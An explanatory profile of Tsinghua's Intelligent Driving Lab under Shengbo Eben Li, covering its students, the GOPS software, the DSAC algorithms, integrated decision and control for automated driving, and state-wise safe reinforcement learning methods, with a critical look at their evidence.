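# Shengbo Eben Li's Intelligent Driving Lab at Tsinghua: students, collaborators and the spread of its safe reinforcement learning

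## The lab and the safety problem it studies

The Intelligent Driving Lab (iDLab) is a research group in the School of Vehicle and Mobility at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leader, Shengbo Eben Li, is a vehicle engineer who works on reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training a controller by trial and error. Since about 2020, Li's students and co-authors have developed methods, mainly for cars, for training controllers that must stay within a safety limit at every moment. Several have since taken jobs at other universities and companies.

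### Li, the textbook and the software

Li has spent most of his career at Tsinghua. His faculty page, Tsinghua University's *Shengbo Eben LI*, lists a doctorate in vehicle engineering from Tsinghua in 2009, with time at Stanford in 2007, and then a postdoctoral post at the University of Michigan. He returned to Tsinghua in 2012 and has been a full professor since 2020. His recent papers also list affiliations with Tsinghua's College of AI and a state key laboratory for green vehicles.

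iDLab divides its research into four areas: perception, decision and motion control for autonomous vehicles; optimal control of automotive systems; reinforcement learning; and optimal filtering, which means estimating the true state of a system from noisy sensors. Optimal control is the older engineering discipline of the set. It starts from a model of a system and looks for the actions over time that give the best total result. Li (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision and Optimal Control*, a Springer textbook of 462 pages, explains how the newer field connects to the older one, and gives part of a chapter to constraints on the state. Li also teaches a graduate course on the same subject.

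The lab's open software, GOPS (General Optimal control Problems Solver), has a similar purpose. It trains controllers with RL. iDLab's *Introduction* to the package begins with a drawback of model predictive control, a common industrial method. The method solves a new optimisation problem at every time step, so it often needs heavy computing while the machine runs. RL can do most of that computing beforehand, but industrial engineers had few accurate and accessible tools for it. GOPS takes models from Simulink, a Matlab tool that many control engineers already use, trains a policy on them and sends the policy back to Simulink for testing. It also includes algorithms for systems with state constraints. GOPS is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. The lab asks commercial users to contact it, though the licence does not require this.

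### The people

Six students did much of the work:

- Jingliang Duan, now an associate professor at the University of Science and Technology Beijing and co-leader of GOPS, is the first author on distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), an algorithm that learns a distribution of future reward instead of only its average.
- Yang Guan was joint first author of integrated decision and control (IDC), the lab's driving architecture, which generates candidate paths and uses a trained network to choose and follow one.
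- Yangang Ren, the other first author of IDC, led its extension to junctions with traffic lights.
- Haitong Ma worked on policies that learn to commit no violations at all.
- Dongjie Yu shared first authorship with Ma on reachability constrained RL, which learns which states are safe from the worst constraint value that lies ahead.
- Yujie Yang, student leader for the second version of GOPS, developed feasible policy iteration, which enlarges the set of safe states as it improves the policy.

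Three collaborators from outside the lab also recur. Jianyu Chen leads a robotics lab at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Changliu Liu leads the Intelligent Control Lab at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and worked remotely with Ma in the summer of 2021. Xianyuan Zhan wrote with Li and Yang on safe offline RL, which learns only from recorded data.

Li co-supervised some of these students. Ma names Li and Sifa Zheng as advisers for a master's degree, and Tsinghua University's *Faculty & Staff* list places both in the same institute of the school. Guan's doctoral advisers were Li and Bo Cheng, who also co-authored several of Duan's papers. Yu took a bachelor's degree under Li and then a master's under Li and Chen. Yu also wrote the textbook's five pages on reachability in constrained RL. Chen co-authored most of Ma's safety papers, so iDLab shares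 the credit for that line of work.

### Why a low average is not enough

Reinforcement learning treats control as a repeated choice. At each time step t the system is in a state x, which for a car might hold its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. A policy, usually a neural network, turns that state into an action such as a steering angle or a braking force. The system moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a number that the designer has set high for good driving. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

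r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this sum forbids anything. A crash can only lower the total, and if the designer sets the penalty too low, the best policy may be one that crashes now and then because it arrives sooner the rest of the time.

Constrained RL adds a separate cost for bad events and puts a ceiling d on its expected total:

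E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

This helps, but the limit applies to an average. Suppose a trip has a cost of 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, ignore discounting, and set the limit d to 0.01. A policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies the constraint, even if the crashes are all in one place. If one trip in ten goes through a busy junction, the policy can crash there on a tenth of those trips, never crash elsewhere, and still pass. Training tends to push the average cost up to the limit, because careful driving usually earns less reward.

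The lab's safety work mostly uses a state-wise constraint instead:

h(x) ≤ 0 at every time step, without end

The task determines the function h. For a car approaching an obstacle, h can be the negative of the distance between them, so h is positive only if the car is inside the obstacle. "Safety" in this literature means keeping a physical system within such stated limits. It does not cover hazards the designer left out of h, the goals an AI system might have, or how people might misuse it.

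Setting the ceiling on total cost to zero amounts to the same requirement, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If costs cannot be negative, they sum to zero only when every one of them is zero. The problem arises in learning, because methods of this type typically use a binary cost, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A car that misses a wall by a centimetre therefore produces the same signal as one that misses it by fifty metres. Distance is a much more informative signal because it shows how close the car came.

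### The feasible region

Even a state-wise constraint, if the controller checks it only for the present moment, gives its warning too late. Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² and cannot swerve. It needs

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

to stop. Now put a stationary obstacle 24 m ahead. The gap is positive, so the car has broken no limit. But if the driver brakes as hard as possible from this moment, the car still reaches the obstacle two seconds later, moving at 4 m/s. A monitor that looked only at the current gap would find nothing wrong for the whole of those two seconds. The last chance to stop went by a twentieth of a second before the example began, when the car crossed the 25 m mark.

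The feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can obey the constraint for ever. For this car it contains every combination of gap d and speed v for which d is at least v²/16. The same condition can take the form of a function,

F(d, v) = v²/16 − d

which is zero or negative inside the region and positive outside it. At 24 m and 20 m/s, h is −24, which looks comfortable, while F is +1: the car is one metre short of the distance it needs. F is an example of a feasibility function. It condenses an endless list of future constraints into one number that a controller can check now.

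Each policy also has its own feasible region, the states from which that policy stays safe. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts 30 m from the obstacle at that speed, it will crash, although a better policy would not. A policy's region can therefore be smaller than the full feasible region but never larger.

This distinction is the main point of the tutorial by Yang and colleagues. Earlier theory came from model predictive control and dealt with controllers that solve their optimisation problem. A half-trained neural network often does not, so that theory is of little use for working out where the network is safe. In the tutorial's braking task, the car can slow by up to 10 m/s², chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, and loses reward in proportion to the square of its braking, which favours gentle braking. After 10 training iterations,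 the policy's feasible region was small and cars at high speed crashed, but after 10,000 the region was close to that of an optimal controller.

The choice of constraint matters as well as the amount of training. The designer has to replace the endless constraint with one a computer can handle, and the replacement can be too loose or too strict. When Yang and colleagues had a model predictive controller check for collisions only two steps ahead, it braked too late and crashed even from some states inside the feasible region. When it checked ten steps ahead, or one second, the problem almost disappeared. They also tried a control barrier function, a type of safety certificate whose conditions guarantee safety if they hold everywhere they are required to. It required a gap of at least k times the squared speed. With k at 0.05, the rule matched the full feasible region. With k at 0.5, it was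 far too cautious and would require a gap of 200 m for a car at 20 m/s, where 20 m is enough. Cars under the stricter rule slowed down at once, and the controller could no longer use many safe states.

The braking car is an easy case because two numbers describe its state and school physics gives the answer. Traffic has many more variables. The standard exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds the feasible region from the worst constraint value met along a trajectory, normally using a grid over all possible states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Neural networks can approximate the result without the grid, and much of the lab's work uses them, but the learned region may be wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations often lack formal guarantees, and that attempts to verify the networks tend to run into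 the same scaling problem. So these methods aim never to break a limit, but in most cases the evidence that a trained network achieves this comes from tests.

### Training before deployment and training during it

Whether a policy must obey the safety constraint while it is still learning depends on where it learns. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes two modes. In offline training and online implementation, the policy learns in a simulator or from a large body of recorded data, and engineers then put it on the real machine. Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so only the finished policy needs to be safe. In simultaneous online training and implementation, the policy keeps learning on the real machine, either from scratch or after some training in simulation, so every intermediate policy must also obey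 the constraint, including the bad early ones.

The first mode is easier, but it depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real one at only 6 m/s² on a wet road, the real stopping distance from 20 m/s is about 33 m. A policy trained to treat a 26 m gap as safe will then crash, even though it never broke a limit in training. Yang and colleagues take the second mode seriously because they consider accurate simulators rare in driving and robotics.

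The difficulty with that mode is circular, because the learner needs data to find out where it is safe but may gather data only where it already knows it is safe. It must judge safety by the worst case its model of the world allows. A car that knows only that its brakes deliver between 6 and 8 m/s² must keep the full 33 m gap. Gentle tests within that margin might narrow the range to 7 to 8 m/s², which would reduce the required gap to about 29 m. The car could then enter states that were previously off limits, collect data there, and narrow the range further.

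Yang and colleagues turn this loop into an algorithm that alternates between finding the largest safe set under the current model and using data from that set to rule out possibilities in the model. Their safe set, which they call a feasible zone, consists of pairs of states and actions, because in a given state some actions may be safe and others not. They prove that the idealised procedure settles at an equilibrium where the zone can't grow further and the model can't become more certain. Computing the model update exactly is intractable in general, so the practical version approximates it. This version committed no safety violations on classic control tasks. The method needs a reasonable initial model, one whose range of possibilities includes the truth, because otherwise the learner could discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. It also needs the real system to behave similarly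 in similar states, or data from inside the safe set would give no information about what lies outside it.

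## Driving policies and their route into industry: Duan, Guan and Ren

Duan, Guan and Ren mostly trained policies in simulation and then put them on a vehicle. All three co-wrote both DSAC and IDC. DSAC is a general learning algorithm with no safety constraint, so a crash counts only as a large negative reward. IDC is a complete driving architecture that enforces safety constraints through a penalty.

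### Why learned values come out too high

DSAC addresses an error in the way RL algorithms estimate value. Most of them learn a Q-value, Q(x, a), which is the expected total of discounted reward if the system takes action a in state x and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning, the simplest case, each update moves Q(x, a) a little way towards a target

y = r + γ max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The estimates contain errors, and the maximum favours actions whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 10, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. Neither estimate is biased, but their maximum is. The inflated number then enters the target for the state before,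 and the error spreads backwards until the policy prefers actions that only look good.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for random behaviour so that the policy explores, deals with this by training two Q networks and using the lower estimate. That can push values too low, and it costs an extra network. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, tried something else. Their network outputs two numbers, the mean Q and the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of returns, a return being the total reward that one run actually collects. Fitting this distribution to the target changes the size of each update to the mean from something proportional to

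y − Q

to something proportional to

(y − Q) / σ²

When σ is 2, the step shrinks to a quarter of its former size, and so does the error that an inflated target passes on. σ tends to grow where outcomes are random or estimates are noisy, and those are also the cases where taking the maximum does the most harm. Duan and colleagues keep σ at 1 or above so that the division never enlarges a step.

The derivation shows that dividing by σ² reduces the bias per update, but not necessarily the bias at the end of training, because the division shrinks the correct part of the step along with the error. The derivation also covers only Q-learning without the exploration bonus. The measured bias therefore matters more than the theory.

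In 2020, on the hardest of five simulated robots, a humanoid that must run without falling, DSAC scored 10,824 against 9,019 for SAC. DSAC's value estimates there were 5% too high, while SAC's were 10% too low. On a two-legged walker, SAC's estimates were more accurate, at 1% too low against DSAC's 18% too high. A later retest by Duan's own team found a larger bias in the original DSAC than in SAC on nine of twelve tasks, including all four for which the 2020 paper had reported bias. The retest used one fixed setting on every task, and the original algorithm needed that setting tuned, which may explain much of the difference.

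### The three refinements

In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed to make learning steadier and remove the need for tuning. The algorithm is called DSAC-T, and the journal version of the paper appeared in 2025.

The first refinement, expected value substitution, reduces noise in the target. The original algorithm drew a random return from the next state's distribution and moved the mean towards it. DSAC-T moves the mean towards the expected return, which has the same average as the random return but varies much less.

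DSAC-T brings back a device that the original DSAC had replaced. It trains two value distributions and uses the one with the lower mean. This may make value estimates slightly low, but underestimation does less damage than overestimation because the policy tends to avoid undervalued actions, so the error doesn't spread. Training is slower than with the original. A thousand iterations on the humanoid took 35.5 seconds, compared with 29.0 for the original and 35.0 for SAC.

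The last refinement makes learning less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, σ² grows a hundredfold, and the original algorithm's steps become far too small. DSAC-T cancels this effect by multiplying the step by the average σ² across a batch of data. States with typical spread then get steps of ordinary size, and only unusually noisy states get smaller ones. When updating σ, the original algorithm also limited how far a sampled return could lie from the mean to a fixed number, whereas DSAC-T sets the limit at three times the average σ. On a simulated running cheetah, a version without this refinement failed to learn an effective policy when the team scaled rewards down to a tenth or a hundredth.

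Eleven of the benchmark's twelve tasks used numerical inputs such as joint positions, and the other, a car-racing game, used images. The team ran every algorithm five times on each task with the same random seeds and nearly the same settings. The score is the best return from the last tenth of each run, averaged over the five runs, so it does not reflect drops in performance near the end of a run. DSAC-T beat or roughly matched SAC and four other standard algorithms on every task. On the racing game, however, its value estimates had the largest bias of the seven algorithms tested.

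### From one peak to several

In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Diffusion Policy* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Duan, developed DSAC-D, which replaces the Gaussians for both returns and actions with diffusion models. A Gaussian has a single peak, which is a problem when a car can pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, because averaging the two would cause a collision. A diffusion model can represent several peaks because it starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible sample remains.

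Six of the nine simulated tasks show the pattern. Each entry is the average score over five runs, with the standard deviation:

| Task | SAC | DSAC-T | DSAC-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,335 ± 695 | 10,829 ± 243 | 11,604 ± 791 |
| Ant | 6,427 ± 804 | 7,086 ± 261 | 9,684 ± 882 |
| Walker2d | 6,200 ± 263 | 6,424 ± 147 | 6,732 ± 89 |
| Hopper | 2,483 ± 943 | 3,660 ± 533 | 4,573 ± 203 |
| HalfCheetah | 16,573 ± 224 | 17,025 ± 157 | 16,409 ± 477 |
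| Swimmer | 140 ± 14 | 138 ± 6 | 286 ± 104 |

Liu and colleagues claim the best performance on all nine tasks, but in the results they report, DSAC-D scores below both DSAC-T and SAC on HalfCheetah. Its average score on Swimmer doubles, with a very wide spread between runs.

The "real vehicle" in their road-style tests was a small automated guided vehicle of the kind that carries goods in warehouses. The DSAC-D policy produced six paths around a stationary obstacle, three to the left and three to the right, while the DSAC-T policy always went the same way. At a mock crossroads, the vehicle met another one driving in a conservative, normal or aggressive style, and followed its reference path with steady errors of 2.7, 3.5 and 5.0 cm respectively. In a similar trial of DSAC-T, a wheeled robot followed a path at 0.28 m/s and steered round a moving obstacle. Both trials are useful evidence that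 a policy can still work when moved from a simulator to a physical machine, but they are little evidence of how it would drive a car in traffic.

### The other DSAC

A second Tsinghua algorithm has the same name. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combines SAC with a learned distribution of returns. Its first author is Xiaoteng Ma of the Department of Automation, not Haitong Ma of iDLab. The algorithm learns quantiles, the levels that the return stays below 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on, so the distribution can take almost any shape.

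Ma and colleagues object that the Gaussian in Duan's version may not capture skewed returns or rare extreme values. The objection seems fair for driving, where most trips end well and a few end in a crash. Ma's version can also train a policy to do well in bad cases, for instance by maximising the average of its worst outcomes. Duan's DSAC-T learns how widely returns vary but still picks actions by their mean return, so modelling the spread helps training but doesn't make the policy cautious.

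### How IDC drives

A conventional automated car predicts what each road user will do, chooses a manoeuvre, plans a trajectory and follows it. These steps run one after another, and more traffic means more predictions. A single network trained end to end is faster, but its choices are hard to interpret and each task tends to need its own carefully tuned reward. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) divides the work differently.

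The upper layer generates candidate paths by fitting smooth curves to the road map, ignoring traffic. The main experiment used three paths per manoeuvre, one for each exit lane. Each path has a suggested speed but doesn't specify when the car should reach each point. Because the paths depend only on fixed features such as lanes, engineers can compute them in advance and store them in the map.

The lower layer handles everything that moves. For each path, it poses an optimal control problem over the next 2.5 seconds: the car should stay close to the path and its suggested speed, use little steering and acceleration, and keep a safe distance from other vehicles and the road edge. The distance rule treats each vehicle as two circles with a radius of 2.5 m. For a red light, the software places two imaginary cars on the stop line. It then selects the path with the lowest objective value.

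Solving these problems while the car is moving would be slow because each can have hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints. IDC therefore trains two networks beforehand. The critic estimates the cost of following a given path from the current state, and the actor outputs steering and acceleration. On the road, the computer runs the critic once per path and passes the path with the lowest estimated cost to the actor. It repeats this choice every tenth of a second. The car may swerve well away from the chosen path to avoid traffic.

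Guan and colleagues tested this on a simulated junction with traffic lights and 800 vehicles an hour in each lane. Each step took under 10 milliseconds on a laptop processor. To check the networks' accuracy and speed, they also ran model predictive control, which solved the problem for every path online. They report computing efficiency an order of magnitude better than the baseline methods, with better safety and traffic flow. Ren's follow-up, *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles* (2021), also deals with junctions with traffic lights and keeps the same two layers.

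### What the penalty does and does not guarantee

The training method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. It minimises

tracking cost + ρ × (sum of squared constraint violations)

averaged over many starting states, where ρ is a penalty weight. After a fixed number of updates the algorithm raises ρ and carries on. Early in training the policy can afford to break constraints while it learns to follow a path, and later this becomes expensive.

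Guan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method converges to an optimal policy with no violations. One condition is that each round of training ends close to the best possible network, with the remaining gap shrinking towards zero, which nobody can normally check for a neural network. Another is that ρ grows without limit. In the published settings, ρ starts at 1 and rises by 10% every 10,000 iterations for 200,000 iterations, so it finishes below 7. At a finite weight, a squared penalty usually leaves small violations, because squaring a tiny breach makes its penalty almost zero. The measured penalty did fall to about zero in the experiments, which is encouraging, but it is an average over sampled states, so a rare state in which the policy crashes would hardly change it.

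The constraint also covers only the next 2.5 seconds, exactly the time that the car in the earlier braking example needs to stop from 20 m/s, though junction speeds are usually lower. It assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and follow a preset rate of turn. The critic learns only the tracking cost, without the penalty, so it doesn't directly penalize a path on which the actor would hit something.

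The team acknowledges that the trained policy has "no strict safety guarantee" and adds a safety shield. Before each action, the shield checks whether the next five predicted states, covering half a second, are free of collisions. If they aren't, it substitutes the nearest action that passes the check. This catches some of the actor's mistakes, but a car braking at 8 m/s² loses only 4 m/s in half a second, and the shield's formula has no solution once no safe action is left. Yang and colleagues later demonstrated the same weakness with a controller that looked two steps ahead. Neither the penalty nor the shield computes the feasible region.

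### Real traffic

The tests in the 2021 paper took place on real roads but with simulated traffic, according to the follow-up by Guan, Tang and colleagues, *Integrated Decision and Control for High-Level Automated Vehicles by Mixed Policy Gradient* (2022). The follow-up tested IDC among real road users. Two of its authors worked at Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, and the test car was a Volvo XC60 with Didi's self-driving system. The team kept Didi's perception, positioning and maps, and replaced its prediction, planning and control with IDC.

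They also changed the training method to mixed policy gradient. The first version learned from a set of equations for how vehicles move, so errors in those equations limited the final policy. Mixed policy gradient computes one direction of improvement from the equations and another from experience in a simulator, then takes a weighted average. This keeps the fast learning that the equations allow while using the experience to correct for their errors. A second change lets the network handle any number of road users in any order and give more weight to those that matter most at each moment. Guan and colleagues present the result as a system that can keep improving from data, although the data in this study came from simulation.

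The car drove 32 scenarios at one signalised junction, including unprotected left turns and crossings with pedestrians. It had no safety failures, decision failures or traffic violations, and each step took an average of 13 milliseconds to compute. This is the best evidence for IDC on a full-sized car, but the test was small. The team designed the scenarios, and in the left turn they describe in detail, they decided beforehand which cars would give way. Even if the 32 scenarios had been random samples of traffic, each run once, seeing no failures would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 9%.

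### Where the three went

Duan finished a doctorate in January 2021 and moved that July to the National University of Singapore as a research fellow. In September 2022 Duan joined the University of Science and Technology Beijing, where the post became tenured the next year. Duan still collaborates with Li. DSAC-T and DSAC-D both came out after the move and have co-authors from Duan's new department.

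After a doctoral thesis on IDC, Guan worked in the autonomous vehicle department of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, from October 2022 to October 2025, then returned to Tsinghua as an assistant researcher. Tsinghua University's faculty page, *Guan Yang*, makes large claims about the commercial use of several methods. It credits IDC with deployment at GAC (a Guangzhou carmaker), Toyota, Didi and Meituan. It links mixed policy gradient to a 2022 Didi award for work between universities and industry, and to the training of Tsinghua's own end-to-end driving models. The page also says that a later method supported Meituan's delivery vehicles over more than 5 million km. That method takes an end-to-end model that has learned from examples and fine-tunes it by RL with data from real vehicles, so the distance is not a test of IDC.

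Other records support parts of this account. Didi's involvement is the clearest, since its employees co-wrote the Volvo study, though that study used a test car rather than a commercial fleet. Toyota helped fund the original DSAC and IDC papers, so it plausibly used the methods, but the funding doesn't show what it did with them. Meituan remained interested after Guan's job there ended. Tsinghua University lists a 686,000 yuan contract with a Meituan company, running to the end of 2027, to train and fine-tune an end-to-end driving model. It also lists a project of about 3 million yuan for the carmaker Dongfeng. The page gives no details of the use at GAC and no rate of crashes or human interventions for the delivery vehicles, so the distance shows how much the method was used but not how safe it is. Guan's CV also includes a claim that IDC computed ten times as efficiently as a baseline in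 road tests, which is consistent with the 2021 paper.

Ren's later work uses a different method. *Self-supervised Pretraining for Integrated Prediction and Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) lists Ren at both Tsinghua and Changan Automobile, a carmaker based in Chongqing. Li is not an author. The paper's planner, Plan-MAE, learns by imitation and has no counterpart to IDC's constraints or trial and error. It first practises filling in hidden parts of recorded scenes, such as half of another car's track or a stretch of lane, and then learns to reproduce what human drivers did over the next five seconds. The training data are 3.1 million segments of driving from Chongqing and Shanghai.

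Plan-MAE came closer to the human drivers' paths than six other planners did, including one adapted from earlier work by Li's group. It also had the lowest collision rate, at 0.112% against 0.116% for the next best, but on a test set of at most 31,000 segments the difference is about one collision. The measure is also generous, because Plan-MAE proposes twelve trajectories and Ren and colleagues count collisions only for the one that turned out closest to the human's, which a car on the road couldn't know in advance. The other vehicles in the test follow their recorded tracks whatever the planner does, so the result doesn't show how Plan-MAE would drive among people who react to it.

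## Learning which states are safe: Ma, Yu, Chen and Liu

IDC applies one penalty weight to every state, and its training does not identify the states from which a car can still avoid a crash. Haitong Ma and Dongjie Yu, with co-author Jianyu Chen, developed methods that learn to identify these states while learning the policy. One of these methods builds on Changliu Liu's earlier work on safe robots.

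### A multiplier for every state

The usual way to train under a cost limit uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight that sets how heavily breaking a constraint counts against reward. Training adjusts the policy to reduce

−(expected reward) + λ × (expected cost − limit)

and meanwhile raises λ whenever the cost is over the limit and lowers it whenever the cost is under. A single λ can only enforce the limit on average. This is how the policy in the earlier example could crash on a tenth of its trips through the busy junction and still pass.

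Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, gave each state its own multiplier. A car can be in infinitely many states, so a neural network takes the state x and outputs λ(x). Training then uses the average, over starting states, of

−(expected reward from x) + λ(x) × (expected cost from x − limit)

A trip that starts at the junction has an expected cost of 0.1, above the limit of 0.01, so λ rises there, and careful driving elsewhere can't offset the excess.

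The multipliers also roughly indicate the feasible region. In theory, λ(x) falls to zero where the policy meets the limit with a margin, settles at a finite value where the limit only just holds, and grows without bound where no policy can meet it. In practice, researchers have to choose a threshold above which they treat λ(x) as infinite. Ma and colleagues chose 2, based on the scale of the rewards and costs.

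They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where the robot had to reach targets while avoiding obstacles and could take a dangerous action at most 10% of the time. In 100 test episodes of a task with moving obstacles, their policy exceeded the limit in 3, while three standard methods that limit only the average exceeded it in 52 to 73. On a second task, their policy exceeded it in 8 episodes and the standard methods in 47 to 77. Their policy also scored lower, with 17.1 against 18.8 to 25.7 on the first task and 7.5 against 11.0 to 18.6 on the second.

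This loss of reward seems to conflict with the paper's theorem that, under some convexity assumptions, limits on each state yield at least as much reward as a limit on the average. But another theorem shows that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limits on each state also meets the average one. The best policy under the stricter limits then can't earn more than the best policy under the average limit, so the two must earn the same reward when both theorems' assumptions hold.

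A larger limitation is that the constraint still only limits expected cost. It applies to each starting state separately, but it allows an episode in which 9% of the actions are dangerous. The later methods are stricter and require h(x) ≤ 0 at every step.

### Liu's safety index

Liu and the control engineer Masayoshi Tomizuka had proposed a different tool in 2014. A safety index φ is a function that works like a store of energy: low in safe states and high in dangerous ones. A controller must choose actions that satisfy

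φ(x′) < max{φ(x) − η, 0}

where x′ is the next state and η is a small positive number. If the index is above zero, it has to come down. If it is at or below zero, it has to stay below. The index is valid if every state has at least one action that satisfies this rule, and a valid index guarantees that a controller can keep the system safe.

The obvious index for avoiding an obstacle is the minimum distance less the actual distance. It fails because distance alone gives its warning too late, as in the braking example, so some states have no action that satisfies the rule. The remedy is to include the rate at which the distance is changing. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, used the form

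φ = σ + Dⁿ − dⁿ − k ḋ

where d is the distance, D is the minimum allowed, and ḋ is the rate of change of d, which is negative when the robot is approaching. The numbers σ, n and k are adjustable.

The braking car shows why these parameters are hard to choose by hand. If σ and D are zero and n is 1, then φ = kv − d, where v is the speed. With k = 1, a car at 20 m/s with a 20 m gap has an index of zero, which looks acceptable, but the car needs 25 m to stop. Raising k to 1.25 puts the boundary at the correct 25 m for that speed. Yet even under full braking at 8 m/s², the index at that point still rises by 10 a second, because the gap closes faster than kv falls. The brakes can stop the index rising at 20 m/s only when k reaches about 2.5, and the rule then requires a gap of 50 m, twice what the car needs.

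Ma and colleagues automatically adjusted σ, n and k while training the policy. Earlier methods needed either a valid index to train a policy or a good controller to find an index. The joint method needs neither, nor a model of how the system moves. It uses the multiplier network again, this time with the index rule as the constraint. Where no action satisfies the rule, the multiplier rises to a preset cap. The training objective then equals a constant plus the cap times the average amount by which the best policy breaks the rule. Adjusting σ, n and k to reduce the same objective therefore corrects the index in exactly the states where the policy could not satisfy the rule. The policy learns fastest, the multipliers more slowly and the index slowest, so that each has nearly settled before the next one moves.

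Ma and colleagues prove that all three converge to a local optimum, though the index may still be invalid in some states there. In experiments on four Safety Gym tasks, with five runs each, only the joint method produced a policy that reached zero violations every time. Three standard methods with a cost limit of zero never did so on any task. A hand-tuned index failed on the tasks with larger obstacles, and the plain distance index did worst. On a simpler problem, they computed the largest possible safe set numerically and found that the learned set lay inside it but was smaller. They attribute this partly to the index formula, which has too few adjustable numbers to fit the true shape.

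### The worst moment ahead

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the index formula. Their network learns a safety value V(x), the highest value of h the system will reach if it starts in state x and follows the policy. In the braking example, h is minus the gap in metres, and a car that brakes fully from 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop. If the gap is 30 m, the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle, so V is −5. If the gap is 24 m, it is one metre too short, so V is +1. The policy's feasible region is the set of states where V is zero or less.

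The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the next step:

V(x) = max{h(x), V(x′)}

A network can therefore learn V from single steps, much as it learns Q-values, without waiting to see how every trip ends. But the equation has too many solutions. If h never exceeds 1,000, then V = 1,000 everywhere satisfies it. Yu and colleagues therefore trained with a discounted form that Jaime Fisac and colleagues had introduced in 2019:

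V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(x′)}

With γ below 1, each update shrinks the difference between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was, so all guesses converge to the same answer. That answer is too optimistic, because every step mixes in a little of the current safety margin, which is larger than the margin later on. For the car with the 24 m gap, steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99 give a discounted value of about −1.1, so a car that is bound to crash counts as safe. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1.

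Fisac's method optimises only for safety, and a car that always takes the safest action may never reach its destination. Yu and colleagues instead maximise reward subject to V(x) ≤ 0 in every feasible starting state. A car with a 30 m gap can then brake at 6.7 m/s² instead of 8, because it still stops in time. Outside the feasible region no policy can meet the constraint, so they minimise V there. The region is unknown in advance, but the multiplier network separates the two cases because λ(x) climbs to its cap in states where V stays positive, which makes safety outweigh reward.

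Yu and colleagues prove that training converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes:

- a finite number of states and actions, and episodes of limited length;
- at least one policy that keeps every feasible starting state safe;
- networks whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs and weights;
- step sizes that shrink on a set schedule, with the value estimates learning fastest, then the policy, then the multipliers.

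Their own experiments depart from most of the theorem's assumptions. Positions and speeds are continuous, training stops after a finite number of steps, and the smoothness of a large network is hard to check. The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't certify any trained policy.

The first test was a double integrator, a point moving along a line with limited acceleration. The learned safe region closely matched the correct one, which a numerical solver can compute. In the second test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that ran from height 0 to height 2 while staying between heights 0.5 and 1.5. The best safe policy follows the circle where it can and flies along the height limit elsewhere, and the learned policy did this with no violations by the end of training. A version with a control barrier function was also safe but only flew back and forth horizontally,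 and a version with a safety index flew above the upper limit. Two other baselines, which used a limit on average cost and a fixed penalty, got higher returns by breaking the height limits.

The third test used Safety Gym robots with 76 or 112 sensor readings as input. Yu and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate, and its returns matched or beat those of the barrier and index versions. The team published training curves but no final scores, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was. They also set the parameters of the barrier and index versions by hand. The tests therefore show how a poorly chosen certificate worsens results, but don't compare the safety value with the index that Ma and Liu's method would have learned.

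The policy is safe only after training. Early in training it often breaks the constraint, because it explores right up to the edge of the region. In 2023 Yu and co-authors, including Ma, Chen, Li and Duan, published an extension that also learns a model of the system and uses a safety value that allows for uncertainty in that model. It adds a second policy, trained only to keep the safety value low. The method switches between the two policies during training, and in testing it uses the safety value to check the main policy's actions.

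### Objections from San Diego

The most detailed criticism comes from a group at the University of California San Diego with no connection to iDLab. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) adopted the aim of Yu's method but objected to the safety value.

One objection is that V, the worst value along the path from x, makes sense only if there is just one path. If the road may be icy or a pedestrian may step out, the same state and policy can lead to many paths. Calling a state feasible only if all of them are safe would rule out most states. Ganai and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the system, starting from x, ever breaks the constraint, and use it to weigh reward against safety in each state.

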